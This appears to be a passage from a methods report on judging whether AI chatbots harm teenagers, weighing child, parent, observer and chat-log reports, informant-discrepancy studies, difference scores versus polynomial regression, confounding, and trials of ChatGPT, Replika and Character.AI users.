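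The evaluator first decides which settings and viewpoints are likely to affect the reports. The settings are usually home and somewhere else, and the viewpoints are usually the child's own and an outside observer's. The evaluator then needs informants whose reports can separate the effect of setting from the effect of viewpoint. A parent observes the child at home and a second observer does so elsewhere, so differences between their reports reflect setting. The child experiences both settings firsthand, so differences between the child's report and the two observers' reports reflect viewpoint.

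The smallest workable number of informants is generally the number of settings plus the number of viewpoints, minus one. Two settings and two viewpoints need three informants. A mother, a father and a teacher wouldn't work, because none of them can report the child's own viewpoint. Distinguishing home, school and online life, with the same two viewpoints, would require at least four informants.

Each informant then answers matching questions about the same child, without consulting the others. Once enough families have taken part, the evaluator runs a principal components analysis, which replaces the three sets of scores with three new, uncorrelated sets. Each new score is a weighted sum of the old ones. The first captures as much of the variation between children as one score can, and the other two account for the rest.

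If the informants were well chosen, the three components should look like this:

- Trait: all three reports have positive weights, so the score is high when everyone reports problems.
- Context: the outside observer and the parent have opposite signs, so the score is high when problems show more away from home.
- Perspective: the child has the opposite sign from the two observers, so the score is low when the child reports more problems than they do.

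This invented example uses simplified weights to show what the extra scores add. The trait score is the plain average of the three ratings, the context score is half of (observer − parent), and the perspective score is the average of the parent's and observer's ratings, minus the child's.

| | First teenager | Second teenager |
|---|---|---|
| Child's report | +1.5 | +0.67 |
| Parent's report | −0.5 | +0.67 |
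| Observer's report | +1.0 | +0.67 |
| **Trait** | +0.67 | +0.67 |
| **Context** | +0.75 | 0 |
| **Perspective** | −1.25 | 0 |

Averaging the reports would give these teenagers the same score. But the first seems to struggle mainly away from home and feels worse than other people realise, while the second has moderate problems that everybody can see. A parent could notice if the second got worse, but might well miss it in the first.

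The real weights are less tidy but give the same pattern. With the weights that Charamut's team found for anxiety in social interactions, the trait scores would be 0.91 and 0.90, the context scores 0.95 and 0.06, and the perspective scores −1.57 and 0.07.

Reading much into one teenager's pattern would be risky, though. If each report had a reliability of .75, noise alone would give the difference between two informants' scores a standard deviation of about 0.7. The gap of 1.5 between the first teenager's parent and observer is about twice that, which suggests a real difference but could still be partly noise.

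The three components together contain the same information as the three original reports, because the analysis only rearranges it. For a single questionnaire, they can't predict an outcome any better than the three reports entered separately. Their advantage is that an evaluator can interpret them, if the labels are correct.

### The 2022 validation study

Charamut and colleagues ran the first study to test whether the labels are correct. The 134 participants were aged 14 and 15 and came from in and around Washington, D.C. Forty-five families had answered an advertisement for a social anxiety assessment, and the other 89 had answered one for a study of parents and children.

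Each adolescent spent about 20 minutes with young-looking research assistants who played unfamiliar teenagers. The tasks were short role-plays, a conversation set on the first day of class, and an impromptu speech. Untrained observers then watched the recordings and filled in the same six questionnaires about the adolescent that the adolescent and parent had completed. These covered two kinds of social anxiety, fear of negative judgement, subtle avoidance, impairment and depression.

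The researchers analysed each questionnaire separately. The table gives the range of loadings across the six.

| Component | Adolescent | Parent | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | .77 to .85 | .68 to .79 | .17 to .68 |
| Context | −.15 to .16 | −.63 to −.27 | .64 to .96 |
| Perspective | −.63 to −.52 | .36 to .56 | .15 to .35 |

The loadings have the signs the model predicts, but the observer's loadings on the trait component vary widely, from .68 for both kinds of social anxiety to .23 for depression and .17 for fear of negative judgement. For the last two, the trait score mostly reflects what adolescents and parents agree on, and the context score is largely the observer's rating. That makes sense, since a stranger watching a teenager give a speech can see nervousness much more easily than depression.

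The signs are also weaker evidence than they seem. Principal components analysis tends to produce this pattern whenever three reports correlate positively and the parent and the observer agree least, whether they disagree because of the setting or because one of them was careless. The labels therefore need a test against outside criteria, and the researchers chose criteria that varied in setting and viewpoint. These criteria correlated with the three scores, each summed over the six questionnaires, as follows.

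| Criterion | Who rated it | Trait | Context | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety during the tasks | Trained raters | .51 | .24 | .02 |
| Social skills during the tasks | Trained raters | −.48 | −.28 | −.11 |
| Conflict at home | Parent | .13 | −.27 | .25 |
| Nervous arousal at rest | Adolescent | .38 | .02 | −.27 |

The trait score explained 26% of the variation in observed anxiety, and the context score added another 6%. For social skills, the figures were 23% and 8%. The context score, which is lost when reports are averaged, therefore helped predict how adolescents behaved with strangers, though much less than the trait score, which reflects what informants agreed on. As the researchers expected, conflict at home was higher when the parent reported more problems than the observer did, and arousal was related to the perspective score. They hadn't predicted that arousal would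 be more strongly related to the trait score.

The main weakness is that every criterion shared something with one of the informants. The trained raters judged the same interactions that the untrained observers had watched, so a teenager having a bad day would have looked anxious to both. Parents rated the conflict and adolescents rated the arousal, so a parent who complains about everything would report more symptoms and more conflict, producing the expected pattern even if setting made no difference. A more convincing test would use one recording of the family at home and another of the adolescent with real friends.

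The study is also small, covers only two years of adolescence and relies on a laboratory observer. The research assistants were older than the adolescents, and nobody checked whether the adolescents believed they were talking to people their own age. *Integrating Multiple Informants' Reports*, an earlier paper on 127 adolescents, found that the trait score helped predict observed social anxiety beyond any single report or a combined score. But it came from the same research project and used an overlapping sample, so it isn't an independent replication.

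### Could a chat log be the third source?

Nobody in the research above has replaced the observer with a coded chat log. Many evaluators could obtain a log, while few can film teenagers with strangers, but several things need testing before they use one this way.

The coder would have to rate the child, using questions that match the ones Nora and her father answered. A score for how often the chatbot encouraged dependence describes the system, so it can't be a third report on Nora's mood. Coders couldn't answer some questions from the log, such as whether she avoids people at school, so they need a "can't tell" option. Two coders, or a person and a language model, should reach similar ratings independently. Ratings from one fortnight should also broadly agree with ratings from the next unless something has changed.

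It is also unclear where the log belongs in the model. The coder is an outsider, but nearly everything they know about Nora comes from her own words, so the log may effectively be a second self-report. Suppose, hypothetically, that the log and the child's answers correlated at .6, and that each correlated with the parent's report at .28. The second component would then contrast the parent's report with both the child's answers and the log, which is a difference in viewpoint. The third would contrast the child's answers with the log. No component would represent setting, so an evaluator who labelled one "context" would be mistaken. A pilot study could check for this problem by calculating the three correlations.

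The chatbot's replies also affect what the child writes. A chatbot that keeps asking about sadness will get more sad messages than one that suggests a word game, even from the same teenager. If an evaluator compares the two chatbots, part of the difference in the children's scores will come from the conversation style. An evaluator could measure this effect by having the same teenagers use both chatbots in random order and checking how much the coded ratings of their mood change when their own answers on a separate form do not.

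The reports must be independent too. Coders shouldn't see the questionnaires, and the evaluator needs to know whether the father has seen the log or summaries of it. If the coder has seen his answers or he has seen the log, their agreement would be another case of correlated errors.

Finally, adding the coded log to Nora's and her father's reports should improve the prediction of something measured without relying on the family or the chatbot, such as school attendance or ratings of a filmed conversation with a friend. The evaluator should say in advance which component should predict which criterion. If the log doesn't improve the prediction, reading a teenager's private messages to get a third score would be hard to justify.

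## What disagreement itself can reveal about harm

An evaluator could treat the disagreement between Nora and her father as evidence instead of trying to resolve it. A teenager whose parent hasn't noticed that she is struggling will probably get less help, so the gap between their reports might predict how she does later. Researchers have tested whether such gaps predict violence, mental health treatment, depression and suicidal thoughts. Their results are mixed, and many of the positive ones come from a method that can't distinguish what the disagreement predicts from what each report predicts on its own.

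### Disagreement and later outcomes

The most developed explanation concerns violence. Goodman, De Los Reyes and Bradshaw (2010), in *Understanding and Using Informants’ Reporting Discrepancies of Youth Victimization*, proposed that disagreement often arises because young people don't tell their parents what happened to them, especially if the relationship is poor. The parents then can't comfort them or find help, and the young people cope worse.

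*Systematic Review of Parent-Youth Discrepancies in Exposures to Community Violence* (Hong, Morelli and colleagues, 2025) covers 14 studies with 12,824 parent-child pairs. Studies that used a single score for agreement or disagreement generally found that children had worse symptoms when they and their parents disagreed more. Studies that distinguished between types of agreement and disagreement had mixed results. Among 1,517 Chicago families, young people whose parents greatly underestimated the violence they had witnessed had more internalising and externalising problems three years later, and committed more offences. But among 6,094 Norwegian families using mental health services, children had more post-traumatic symptoms when both they and their caregivers reported violence than when only one did.

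An American study of 854 children at risk of maltreatment also found that agreement could be a bad sign. Children had the worst mental health, both at age 8 and four years later, if they and their caregivers both reported at age 8 that the child had seen a lot of violence. Hong and colleagues suggest that parents may be more likely to know about violence when it is severe. An evaluator who treated agreement as reassuring could therefore overlook the children who are doing worst.

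The person who reports the outcome matters too. In another study in the review, parents who reported more victimisation than their children also reported more aggression in those children. Children who reported at least as much victimisation as their parents also reported more symptoms of their own. Each person's general outlook could explain both results.

*Parent-adolescent disagreement regarding psychopathology in adolescents from the general population* (Ferdinand, van der Ende and Verhulst, 2004) followed Dutch 15- to 18-year-olds for four years. Sixteen discrepancy scores predicted poor outcomes such as police contact, expulsion and self-harm, compared with 20 scores from parents alone and 23 from adolescents alone. But the researchers tested eight kinds of problem against about a dozen outcomes, so chance would produce some of these findings. Some outcomes were also very rare. Four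 participants had attempted suicide, and four had deliberately harmed themselves.

The same researchers found little when they compared parents' ratings with teachers' in two 2007 studies. In *Parent-teacher disagreement regarding behavioral and emotional problems in referred children*, the separate ratings predicted poor outcomes, but the discrepancies added nothing useful, and the researchers concluded that they "should not alert clinicians". *Parent-teacher disagreement regarding psychopathology in children* reached the same general conclusion, except that children had a higher risk of self-harm or attempted suicide when their parents rated them as more aggressive than their teachers did.

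Treatment results are no more consistent. Ferdinand and colleagues cite a 1997 study in which anxious children improved more slowly if they and their parents disagreed about the anxiety. In *Target problem (mis) matching*, 67.4% of anxious young people agreed with their parents on at least one problem to work on. Agreement had no significant effect on whether they dropped out or recovered, but it did predict some measures of the parents' satisfaction.

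*Examining caregiver-adolescent symptom agreement and its influence on treatment outcomes* (Kroll, Hessdorf and colleagues, 2025) covers 763 teenagers in an online treatment programme run by Charlie Health, where several of the researchers work. Teenagers improved more if their caregivers had rated their symptoms as more severe than the teenagers themselves did. Agreement didn't predict whether they completed treatment. The researchers predicted each teenager's symptoms at discharge from the caregiver's score at intake minus the teenager's. But teenagers who report mild symptoms at intake are more likely both to have a caregiver who gives a higher rating and to report mild symptoms at discharge. Unless the analysis also accounts for the teenager's starting score, this pattern could appear even if the caregiver's opinion were irrelevant. Only about 5% of eligible families took part, and the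 caregivers and teenagers answered different questionnaires.

The newest evidence on suicidal thoughts comes from *Discordance Between Thoughts of Death and Suicidal Ideation Among Latinx Youth* (O'Reilly, Dellucci and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 Latinx teenagers and their caregivers. Sixteen teenagers reported recent thoughts of killing themselves, but for ten of them, the caregiver did not report it. With each extra point on a six-point scale of family conflict, the odds that a teenager reported such thoughts and the caregiver didn't were 6.67 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.91 to 23.31).

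This doesn't establish that conflict keeps caregivers unaware. In most of the other families, neither person reported any suicidal thoughts, so the result could mean that suicidal thoughts are more common in families with more conflict. A better test would compare the ten teenagers whose caregivers didn't know with the six whose caregivers did, but 16 teenagers are too few. The paper also gives exactly the same odds ratio and interval for the reverse pattern, which occurred in only three families, so at least one of these results is probably a mistake. All the answers came from one survey, which can't show what happened later.

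Disagreement about the relationship itself may be more informative. In a ten-month study of 226 parents and their children aged 7 to 17, both rated how accepting the parent was. After adjusting for the children's initial symptoms, the researchers found that later depressive symptoms were highest among children who rated their parents as low in acceptance while the parents rated themselves as high. Such a child may feel rejected by a parent who sees no reason to change.

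Observers' ratings of parental acceptance correlated at .29 with the children's ratings and .25 with the parents' own, so neither group's view was clearly more accurate. The children also reported their own depressive symptoms, and the result may not apply to most families because 57% of the parents had major depression.

### Why subtracting one report from the other misleads

The usual way to study disagreement is to calculate a difference score, the child's rating minus the parent's, and use it to predict an outcome:

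outcome = *b*₀ + *b* × (child − parent) = *b*₀ + *b* × child − *b* × parent

Using a difference score means assuming that the two reports have effects of equal size in opposite directions. If the child's report predicts depression and the parent's does not, the difference score will still predict depression, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that disagreement is harmful.

A difference score also contains no new information. As *Theory of Mind and Social Informant Discrepancy in Autism* explains, its correlation with anything else depends entirely on the two original reports:

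correlation of difference with outcome = (*r*(child) × *s*(child) − *r*(parent) × *s*(parent)) ÷ *s*(difference)

Here each *r* is a report's correlation with the outcome, and each *s* is a standard deviation.

Nelemans, Branje and colleagues (2016), in *Discrepancies Between Perceptions of the Parent–Adolescent Relationship and Early Adolescent Depressive Symptoms*, published all the numbers needed to check this. They asked 497 Dutch adolescents, most of them about 13, and their parents how much conflict they had with each other. The adolescents also reported their own depressive symptoms. For mothers, the formula gives

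(.33 × .58 − .26 × .53) ÷ .58 ≈ .09

For fathers, it gives

(.32 × .56 − .16 × .50) ÷ .52 ≈ .19

Nelemans and colleagues found exactly these correlations for the difference scores, .09 for mothers and .19 for fathers. The father's figure is higher because fathers' reports correlated less strongly with depression than mothers' did (.16 compared with .26). If fathers' reports had also correlated at .26, the father's figure would have been about .09 too. The two figures therefore don't show that disagreement with a father is worse for a teenager than disagreement with a mother.

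Squaring the difference so that only its size matters doesn't solve the problem. The result, child² − 2 × child × parent + parent², forces three separate effects into fixed proportions. Squaring also treats a parent who misses a child's distress the same as a parent who sees distress the child doesn't report.

### Both reports, their squares and their product

Polynomial regression removes these restrictions by estimating each effect separately. If *C* is the child's report and *P* the parent's, each measured from its average, then

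outcome = *b*₀ + *b*₁*C* + *b*₂*P* + *b*₃*C*² + *b*₄*CP* + *b*₅*P*²

The interaction, *b*₄, shows whether one report changes what the other predicts. A small increase in the child's report changes the predicted outcome at a rate of

*b*₁ + 2*b*₃*C* + *b*₄*P*

Suppose the parent and child both rate conflict, and the outcome is depression. If *b*₄ is positive, the child's report of conflict predicts more depression when the parent also reports conflict. If it is negative, the child's report predicts more depression when the parent reports little conflict, which fits the idea that an unaware parent makes things worse. If it is zero, the parent's report doesn't change what the child's report predicts. An evaluator has to check the direction of the scales before interpreting the sign, because high scores are good for acceptance but bad for conflict.

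The squared terms are necessary because the two reports are correlated. If depression rises faster at high levels of conflict, that curve may appear as an interaction between the reports in a model without squared terms.

Nelemans and colleagues found a positive interaction for mothers and a negative one for fathers. Their published coefficients imply the following differences in depression score from a family where both reports are average. High and low mean one standard deviation above and below average. The adolescents' depression scores had a standard deviation of 11.3.

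| Reported conflict | Mother and adolescent | Father and adolescent |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | +5.3 | +3.6 |
| Adolescent high, parent low | −2.1 | +6.9 |
| Adolescent low, parent high | −2.7 | −2.1 |
| Both low | −5.6 | −5.1 |

Depression was highest when mothers and adolescents agreed that they had a lot of conflict, but in the comparison with fathers, it was highest when only the adolescent reported a lot of conflict. The result for mothers contradicted the researchers' prediction that disagreement would be the bad sign. They suggest that a parent and child who agree they have a lot of conflict may still be a poor fit. That is reasonable, but because the explanation could fit either result, it gives an evaluator little help in predicting what another study would find.

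The paper also overstates the interactions. Its stated comparison is between parents one standard deviation above and below average, but its figures match parents a full point above and below, about twice as far from average. Fathers averaged 1.51 on a scale that starts at 1, so no father could score a full point lower. At one standard deviation below average, an extra point of conflict reported by the adolescent predicts about 10.7 more points of depression, not the published 13.5.

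Neither the interactions nor the difference scores predicted depression a year later once the researchers accounted for earlier symptoms. In the model for mothers, the mother's own report of conflict still helped predict later symptoms, so one person's report was more useful than the disagreement. *Parent–adolescent discrepancies in perceptions of parental warmth* describes the father result as longitudinal, but that result appeared only when the researchers measured conflict and depression at the same time.

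Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Are parents as great as they think they are?*, did find a link over a longer period. They began with 444 young people in American families of Chinese origin, aged about 13, and 324 remained in the study at about 21. After accounting for earlier symptoms, the researchers found that children had more depressive symptoms eight years later when their mothers had reported less hostility towards them than the children had. Predicted symptoms were about a quarter of a standard deviation higher when a mother's hostility rating was one point below average and her child's was one point above, on a seven-point scale.

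The finding is weaker than it sounds, because only one of the four models gave a significant result (*p* = .031). The result for mothers' warmth was marginal, and neither result for fathers was significant. If the four tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about one time in eight.

Wen's team also based their conclusion on response surface analysis, which uses the polynomial coefficients to describe how the outcome changes as two reports move together or apart. Their test of the direction of disagreement depends on *b*₁ − *b*₂, which differs from zero whenever the child's report predicts the outcome more strongly than the mother's does, even without any interaction. Neither report predicted later depression on its own after adjustment, but the child's could still have had a small effect.

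Latent difference scores address another weakness of subtraction, which is noise. If two reports each have a reliability of .75 and correlate at .55, the difference between them has a reliability of only .44. Researchers can instead use the separate questions on each form to estimate the parent's and child's underlying scores with random error removed, then model the average and difference of those scores. Including the average allows the two reports to have different effects. But testing whether one report changes what the other predicts still requires a product term.

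*Parent–adolescent discrepancies in perceptions of parental warmth* used this method with 1,219 families from nine countries, when the children were about 11, 13 and 16. Larger discrepancies about warmth were associated with more internalising symptoms at the same age but did not predict later symptoms. The paper also describes a later Dutch study, led by Nelemans, in which the overall quality of the relationship with the mother predicted symptoms better than disagreement did. In that study, adolescents' symptoms also predicted later disagreement with their mothers, so distress may sometimes cause disagreement.

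### Patterns to investigate in young users of AI

None of these studies asked whether disagreement predicts harm from a chatbot. An evaluator can still use patterns of disagreement to decide what to check next, as in the table below. **Every row contains hypotheses, not findings.**

| Child's report | Guardian's report | Log | Possible harm | Harmless explanation | What would help to separate them |
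|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | No concerns | Full of disclosure | She tells the chatbot things that nobody able to help her knows | She is having a bad fortnight, her friends know, and she uses the chatbot like a diary | Private questions about whom she has told, and weekly mood ratings for a month |
| Content | Worried | Heavy use at night | She is losing sleep and has got used to being tired | It is the school holidays, and she sleeps late after writing stories with the chatbot | Two weeks of sleep records during term |
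| Content | Worried | Light, ordinary use | She has deleted conversations or moved to another app | Her guardian has read an alarming news story | A check of all her devices and apps, with her consent, and dated examples from the guardian |
| Content | No concerns | Messages about self-harm | She is hiding suicidal thoughts from both the evaluator and her family | She is writing fiction, or someone else used the account | A prompt, private conversation with a clinician |
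| Feels worse after chatting | Thinks it helps | Kind replies | Long conversations keep her going over the same quarrel | She opens the chatbot only when she is already upset | Mood ratings before and after chats, and on equally bad evenings without one |
| Distressed | No concerns | Hardly any use | She is hiding serious distress from everyone around her | She answered the survey on a bad day | The same mood questions two weeks later, and a teacher's report |

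In the row about self-harm, the clinician should speak to the child before anyone tries to decide which explanation is more likely.

Nora's case is closest to the second row. Sleep records could show whether the late conversations reduce her sleep or only shift it later. They wouldn't show why she gave up football, so the evaluator would also need to ask her.

A pattern in the table shouldn't count as a warning by itself, because disagreement is common even in families with no serious problem. Sorting people into "content" and "distressed" also discards information and depends on arbitrary cut-offs. *Examining parent and youth experiences of familism* warns of both problems with similar groupings. An evaluator with data from enough families should analyse the full scores and use the table only to choose follow-up questions.

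### Hidden distress, family strain or an effect of the AI system

An evaluator could draw three quite different conclusions from the same disagreement, and each needs different evidence.

The first is that the child is distressed and her guardian doesn't know. If Nora reported low mood and her father reported none, her answer would be the main evidence of distress. His would suggest that he doesn't know about it and so can't help. To confirm this, the evaluator could ask Nora privately whether she has told him, and assess her mood with something other than the same questionnaire, such as a clinical interview.

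In the Norwegian and American studies of violence, children were worst off when both child and parent reported a lot of it, so a parent's agreement doesn't mean that a distressed child is safe. An evaluator should therefore give a child's report of distress the same urgency whether or not her parent shares her concern. Disagreement mainly affects what kind of help she needs, because somebody may first have to help her tell her parent.

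The second conclusion is that parent and child are not getting on. Jørgensen, Vestergaard and colleagues (2024), in *Attachment Problems and Mentalizing Capacity Relate to Parent–Child Informant Discrepancies*, studied 91 Danish girls aged 14 to 17 with borderline personality disorder. Girls who reported more internalising symptoms than their parents reported for them also described more problems in their attachment to their parents, but closer attachment to their friends. The researchers suggest that girls who don't feel recognised at home may turn to friends. Some teenagers might turn to a chatbot for the same reason, although the researchers didn't ask about chatbots. The girls rated both their symptoms and their relationships, so a girl's anger at her parents could have affected both ratings.

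Disagreement between a parent and an adolescent about their arguments at home may be better evidence of strain than disagreement about the adolescent's mood. *Using informant discrepancies in report of parent–adolescent conflict to predict hopelessness* points out that both people are present for their arguments, so their reports are less likely to differ because one knows something the other doesn't. But some disagreement is a normal part of growing up. *Parent–adolescent discrepancies in perceptions of parental warmth* cites a study in which parents' and adolescents' reports of conflict moved further apart between the ages of 13 and 15. An evaluator who suspects strain should ask both people about specific arguments and, if both consent, have an independent observer rate a conversation between them.

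The third conclusion, that the AI system caused the disagreement or the harm behind it, requires much more evidence. Suppose a survey of 1,000 families finds a distressed child with an unaware parent in 25% of families where the child uses a companion chatbot heavily, and in 14% of the others. That difference alone would not show that chatbots lead teenagers to stop confiding in their parents.

The invented figures below produce that result even though the chatbot has no effect. They show how many families have a distressed child and an unaware parent.

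| | Heavy chatbot use | Other families |
|---|---|---|
| High family conflict | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Lower family conflict | 10 of 100 | 70 of 700 |
| **All families** | **50 of 200 (25%)** | **110 of 800 (14%)** |

Within each level of family conflict, heavy users are no more likely than other teenagers to have this pattern. The overall difference arises because teenagers in high-conflict families are more likely both to use the chatbot heavily and to hide their distress.

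The same 25% and 14% could also arise because teenagers who already hide their distress seek out chatbots, or because chatbots replace conversations with parents. We can't tell these explanations apart from a single survey, because it doesn't establish whether the hiding or the chatbot use came first. A chat log can show that Nora told the chatbot about her quarrel, but not whether she would otherwise have told her father.

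Adjusting the results for family conflict would help only if the conflict came first and the evaluator measured it well. Parents and teenagers disagree about conflict too, so the adjustment might remove only part of its influence. And if arguments about the chatbot caused the conflict, adjusting for it would hide some of the chatbot's harm.

Asking families to remember how things were before the chatbot isn't a good substitute for an earlier measurement. Few studies track disagreement about internalising problems through early adolescence, according to *The role of smartphones in adolescent-parent discrepancy in reporting adolescents’ internalizing problems*. Evaluators therefore have little basis for estimating how much Nora's and her father's reports would have diverged without the chatbot. A child's use of a chatbot may also change what a parent knows.

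## Measuring whether the AI system caused a change

If Nora's father rates her mood higher in December than he did in September, Nora may be happier, or he may know less about her because she now talks to the chatbot instead of him on bad evenings. An evaluator needs a reasonably accurate report to measure her mood once, but measuring a change also requires that the report's errors stay the same over time, and some way of estimating how Nora would have been without the chatbot.

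Random assignment solves the second problem. If chance decides which teenagers get a chatbot, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, including family conflict and earlier distress. But it doesn't keep the reports stable, because a family nearly always knows whether a teenager has a chatbot. A drug trial can hide who is getting the drug by giving the comparison group an identical dummy pill. In a chatbot study, a father who has read alarming news stories may start looking for signs of withdrawal, and a teenager who enjoys the app may want the study to show that it helps.

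### When a chatbot changes what parents know

The chatbot can also change the informants. In this invented example, 200 of 1,000 teenagers are distressed both before and after a chatbot becomes available. Parents are aware of 50% of the cases before but 30% after, because the teenagers now confide in the chatbot. To keep the example simple, parents never report distress that isn't there, and teenagers always answer honestly.

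| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed teenagers | 200 | 200 |
| Cases parents know about | 100 | 60 |
| Parent-reported distress | 10% | 6% |
| Self-reported distress | 20% | 20% |

Parent-reported distress has fallen by two-fifths, although the children are no less distressed. A randomised trial would produce the same false result, with parents reporting distress in 6% of the chatbot group and 10% of the comparison group, because the chatbot did change what parents reported. A larger trial would make the evaluator more confident in the wrong conclusion that the chatbot reduced children's distress.

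Parents' reports could even hide serious harm. If parents know about only 30% of cases, actual distress would have to rise from 20% to 33% of teenagers before parent-reported distress returned to 10%.

If a chatbot persuaded teenagers to talk to their parents, and parents became aware of 70% of cases, parent-reported distress would rise to 14% and the chatbot would appear to have made teenagers worse. An evaluator who relied on parents' reports would then prefer a chatbot that left them unaware of their children's distress.

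Matched reports can reveal this. The evaluator can take the teenagers who report distress, calculate the share whose parent also reports it, and compare that share between the two groups. Here it would be 50% in the comparison group and 30% in the chatbot group. But the check depends on the teenagers' own reports staying stable, and a chatbot could change those too. Many chatbots in SAFE-Teen offered diagnoses, and a teenager who has learned to call her worry an anxiety disorder may score it higher on a questionnaire without feeling any worse.

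### Who reports the benefit in therapy trials

Psychotherapy researchers have dealt with similar problems for decades. Weisz and colleagues (2017), in *Youth Psychological Therapy*, combined 447 randomised trials from 1963 to 2013. Right after treatment, young people who had received therapy were on average 0.46 standard deviations better off than the comparison groups, but the size of the benefit depended on who reported it.

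| | Young person | Parent | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All trials with these reports** | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| ADHD | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Conduct problems | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Anxiety | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Depression | 0.32 | 0.15 | −0.41 |
| **Behavioural therapy with the child** | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| **Behavioural therapy through parents or family** | 0.36 | 0.51 | −0.06 |

The negative figure for depression means teachers rated treated children as doing worse than untreated ones, but it comes from fewer than five studies.

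Weisz and colleagues suggest that teachers may be the least biased informants, because they are least likely to know who received treatment. The last two rows are consistent with this. When therapists worked with the child, all three informants reported about the same benefit. When therapists worked through the parents, the parents reported the largest benefit and teachers reported none. But parents who have learned to handle arguments better may really have a calmer child at home, and a teacher wouldn't see that. The averages also come from partly different trials, since 239 studies included young people's reports and only 108 included teachers'.

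The benefit parents reported also depended on the comparison group. It was 0.60 in trials where that group had no treatment or was on a waiting list, but only 0.24 where it had a placebo therapy, which offers attention without the supposed active ingredient. Teachers' estimates hardly differed, at 0.36 and 0.34. If parents' estimates fell only because placebo therapies helped children, teachers' estimates should probably have fallen too. Parents' hopes likely explain part of the difference, though the two sets of trials may have differed in other ways.

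Parents don't always overstate benefits, so an evaluator can't correct their reports by subtracting a standard amount. Eckshtain and colleagues (2019), in *Psychotherapy for Youth Depression*, analysed 55 trials and found a benefit of 0.39 by young people's reports, −0.06 by parents' reports, and 0.46 by the reports of other informants, who included siblings, peers, teachers and therapists. *Impact of Psychotherapy for Children and Adolescents with Anxiety Disorders* gives a larger benefit by parents' reports (0.67) than by children's (0.31) for the everyday functioning of anxious children.

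Eckshtain's team also compared outcomes that participants could influence with outcomes they couldn't influence or didn't know were being assessed. The average benefit was 0.34 for the first kind and 0.09 for the second, and the 0.09 was not reliably different from zero. Judging a chatbot entirely by questionnaires may therefore overstate its benefit.

### Blind raters have their own problems

The obvious remedy is to use a rater who doesn't know which group the child is in. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly for ADHD. *The challenge of evaluating ADHD parenting interventions* (van der Oord, Dekkers and colleagues, 2025) discusses two earlier meta-analyses of behavioural treatments, mostly parent training. People close to the treatment, usually parents, reported a moderate improvement in ADHD symptoms (effect size 0.36), but raters who were probably blind to the treatment reported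 none.

The paper offers five explanations. Parents may want to give a good impression, may have become more tolerant of the same behaviour, or may see less defiance and assume that attention has also improved. The improvement may instead be real but limited to the home. Or the blind ratings may be poor, because a stranger who visits for one short session can easily miss the morning and bedtime routines, when most of the trouble occurs.

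A general wish to please the researchers doesn't explain the gap very convincingly, because parents and blind raters gave similar results for conduct problems. Greater tolerance could also be good for the child, even if it isn't the same as fewer symptoms. And the gap may not last. *Sustained improvements by behavioural parent training for children with attention‐deficit/hyperactivity disorder* (Doffer, Dekkers and colleagues, 2023) found similar improvements from before treatment to a later follow-up whether or not the raters were blind.

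*Computerized cognitive training in attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD)* (Westwood, Parlatini and colleagues, 2023) tried to separate the effect of raters being blind to treatment from the effect of where they observed the child. In 14 trials with probably blind raters, computer exercises had no reliable effect on total ADHD symptoms and slightly improved attention (effect size 0.17). In the five trials where blind raters assessed attention in the setting where the training happened, the effect size was 0.40. Five trials are not many, but the result suggests that some blind raters missed improvement because they saw the children in a different setting. Similarly, a teacher who doesn't know that Nora uses a chatbot can't be biased by that knowledge, but may miss its effects because the teacher doesn't see her at midnight.

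### Trials and long-term studies of chatbot users

The largest of the chatbot trials described here compared different ways of using the same product. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive one, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Participants reported their own loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

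Across all nine groups, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks but spent slightly less time with other people. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. No group went without a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it.

The study can compare the versions. At the same amount of daily use, people in both voice groups were less lonely and less dependent than those in the text group, and people assigned personal topics were lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own. All of these differences were very small.

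Holding daily use constant may also have hidden part of the effect. People used the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day on average, the neutral voice for 5.6 and text for 4.4. If a voice leads people to talk longer, and talking longer makes them lonelier, the adjustment removes that harm from the comparison. Comparing the groups as assigned, without the adjustment, would include it. The study took its baseline measurement of dependence after a week of use, so it could have missed any dependence that developed in the first few days.

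Heavier users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the study, even after the researchers accounted for differences at the start. This finding attracted the most attention, but the researchers didn't randomly assign participants to use the chatbot heavily. A participant who was having a bad month might have talked to it more for that reason.

The Replika trial did include a group that did not use the chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games, for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. Participants completed surveys on days 1, 7, 14 and 21. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on their social health or relationships.

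Within the chatbot group, people who saw Replika as more humanlike said it had affected their relationships more, and people who wanted more social connection tended to see it as more humanlike. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a possible mechanism. But they didn't randomly assign how humanlike Replika seemed, and participants judged the chatbot's impact for themselves. The main impact score also didn't distinguish benefit from harm, so someone who thought Replika had greatly helped their friendships scored the same as someone who thought it had greatly harmed them.

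Three or four weeks may be too short for a chatbot to displace a friendship. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and resurveyed 439 of them about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the first survey tended to do so at the second, and heavier use at the second survey was associated with lower wellbeing, even after the researchers controlled for earlier wellbeing. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person. Earlier use had no direct association with later wellbeing once the analysis included later use.

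The researchers conclude that less in-person contact mainly explains the link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing, but their coefficients suggest otherwise. For intensity of use, the path through in-person contact was about −0.02 and the remaining direct path was −0.06, so contact accounted for less than a third of the total. The direct path wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show it was zero. The study also measured in-person contact only at the second survey, at the same time as chatbot use, so people could have become isolated for another reason and then turned to chatbots.

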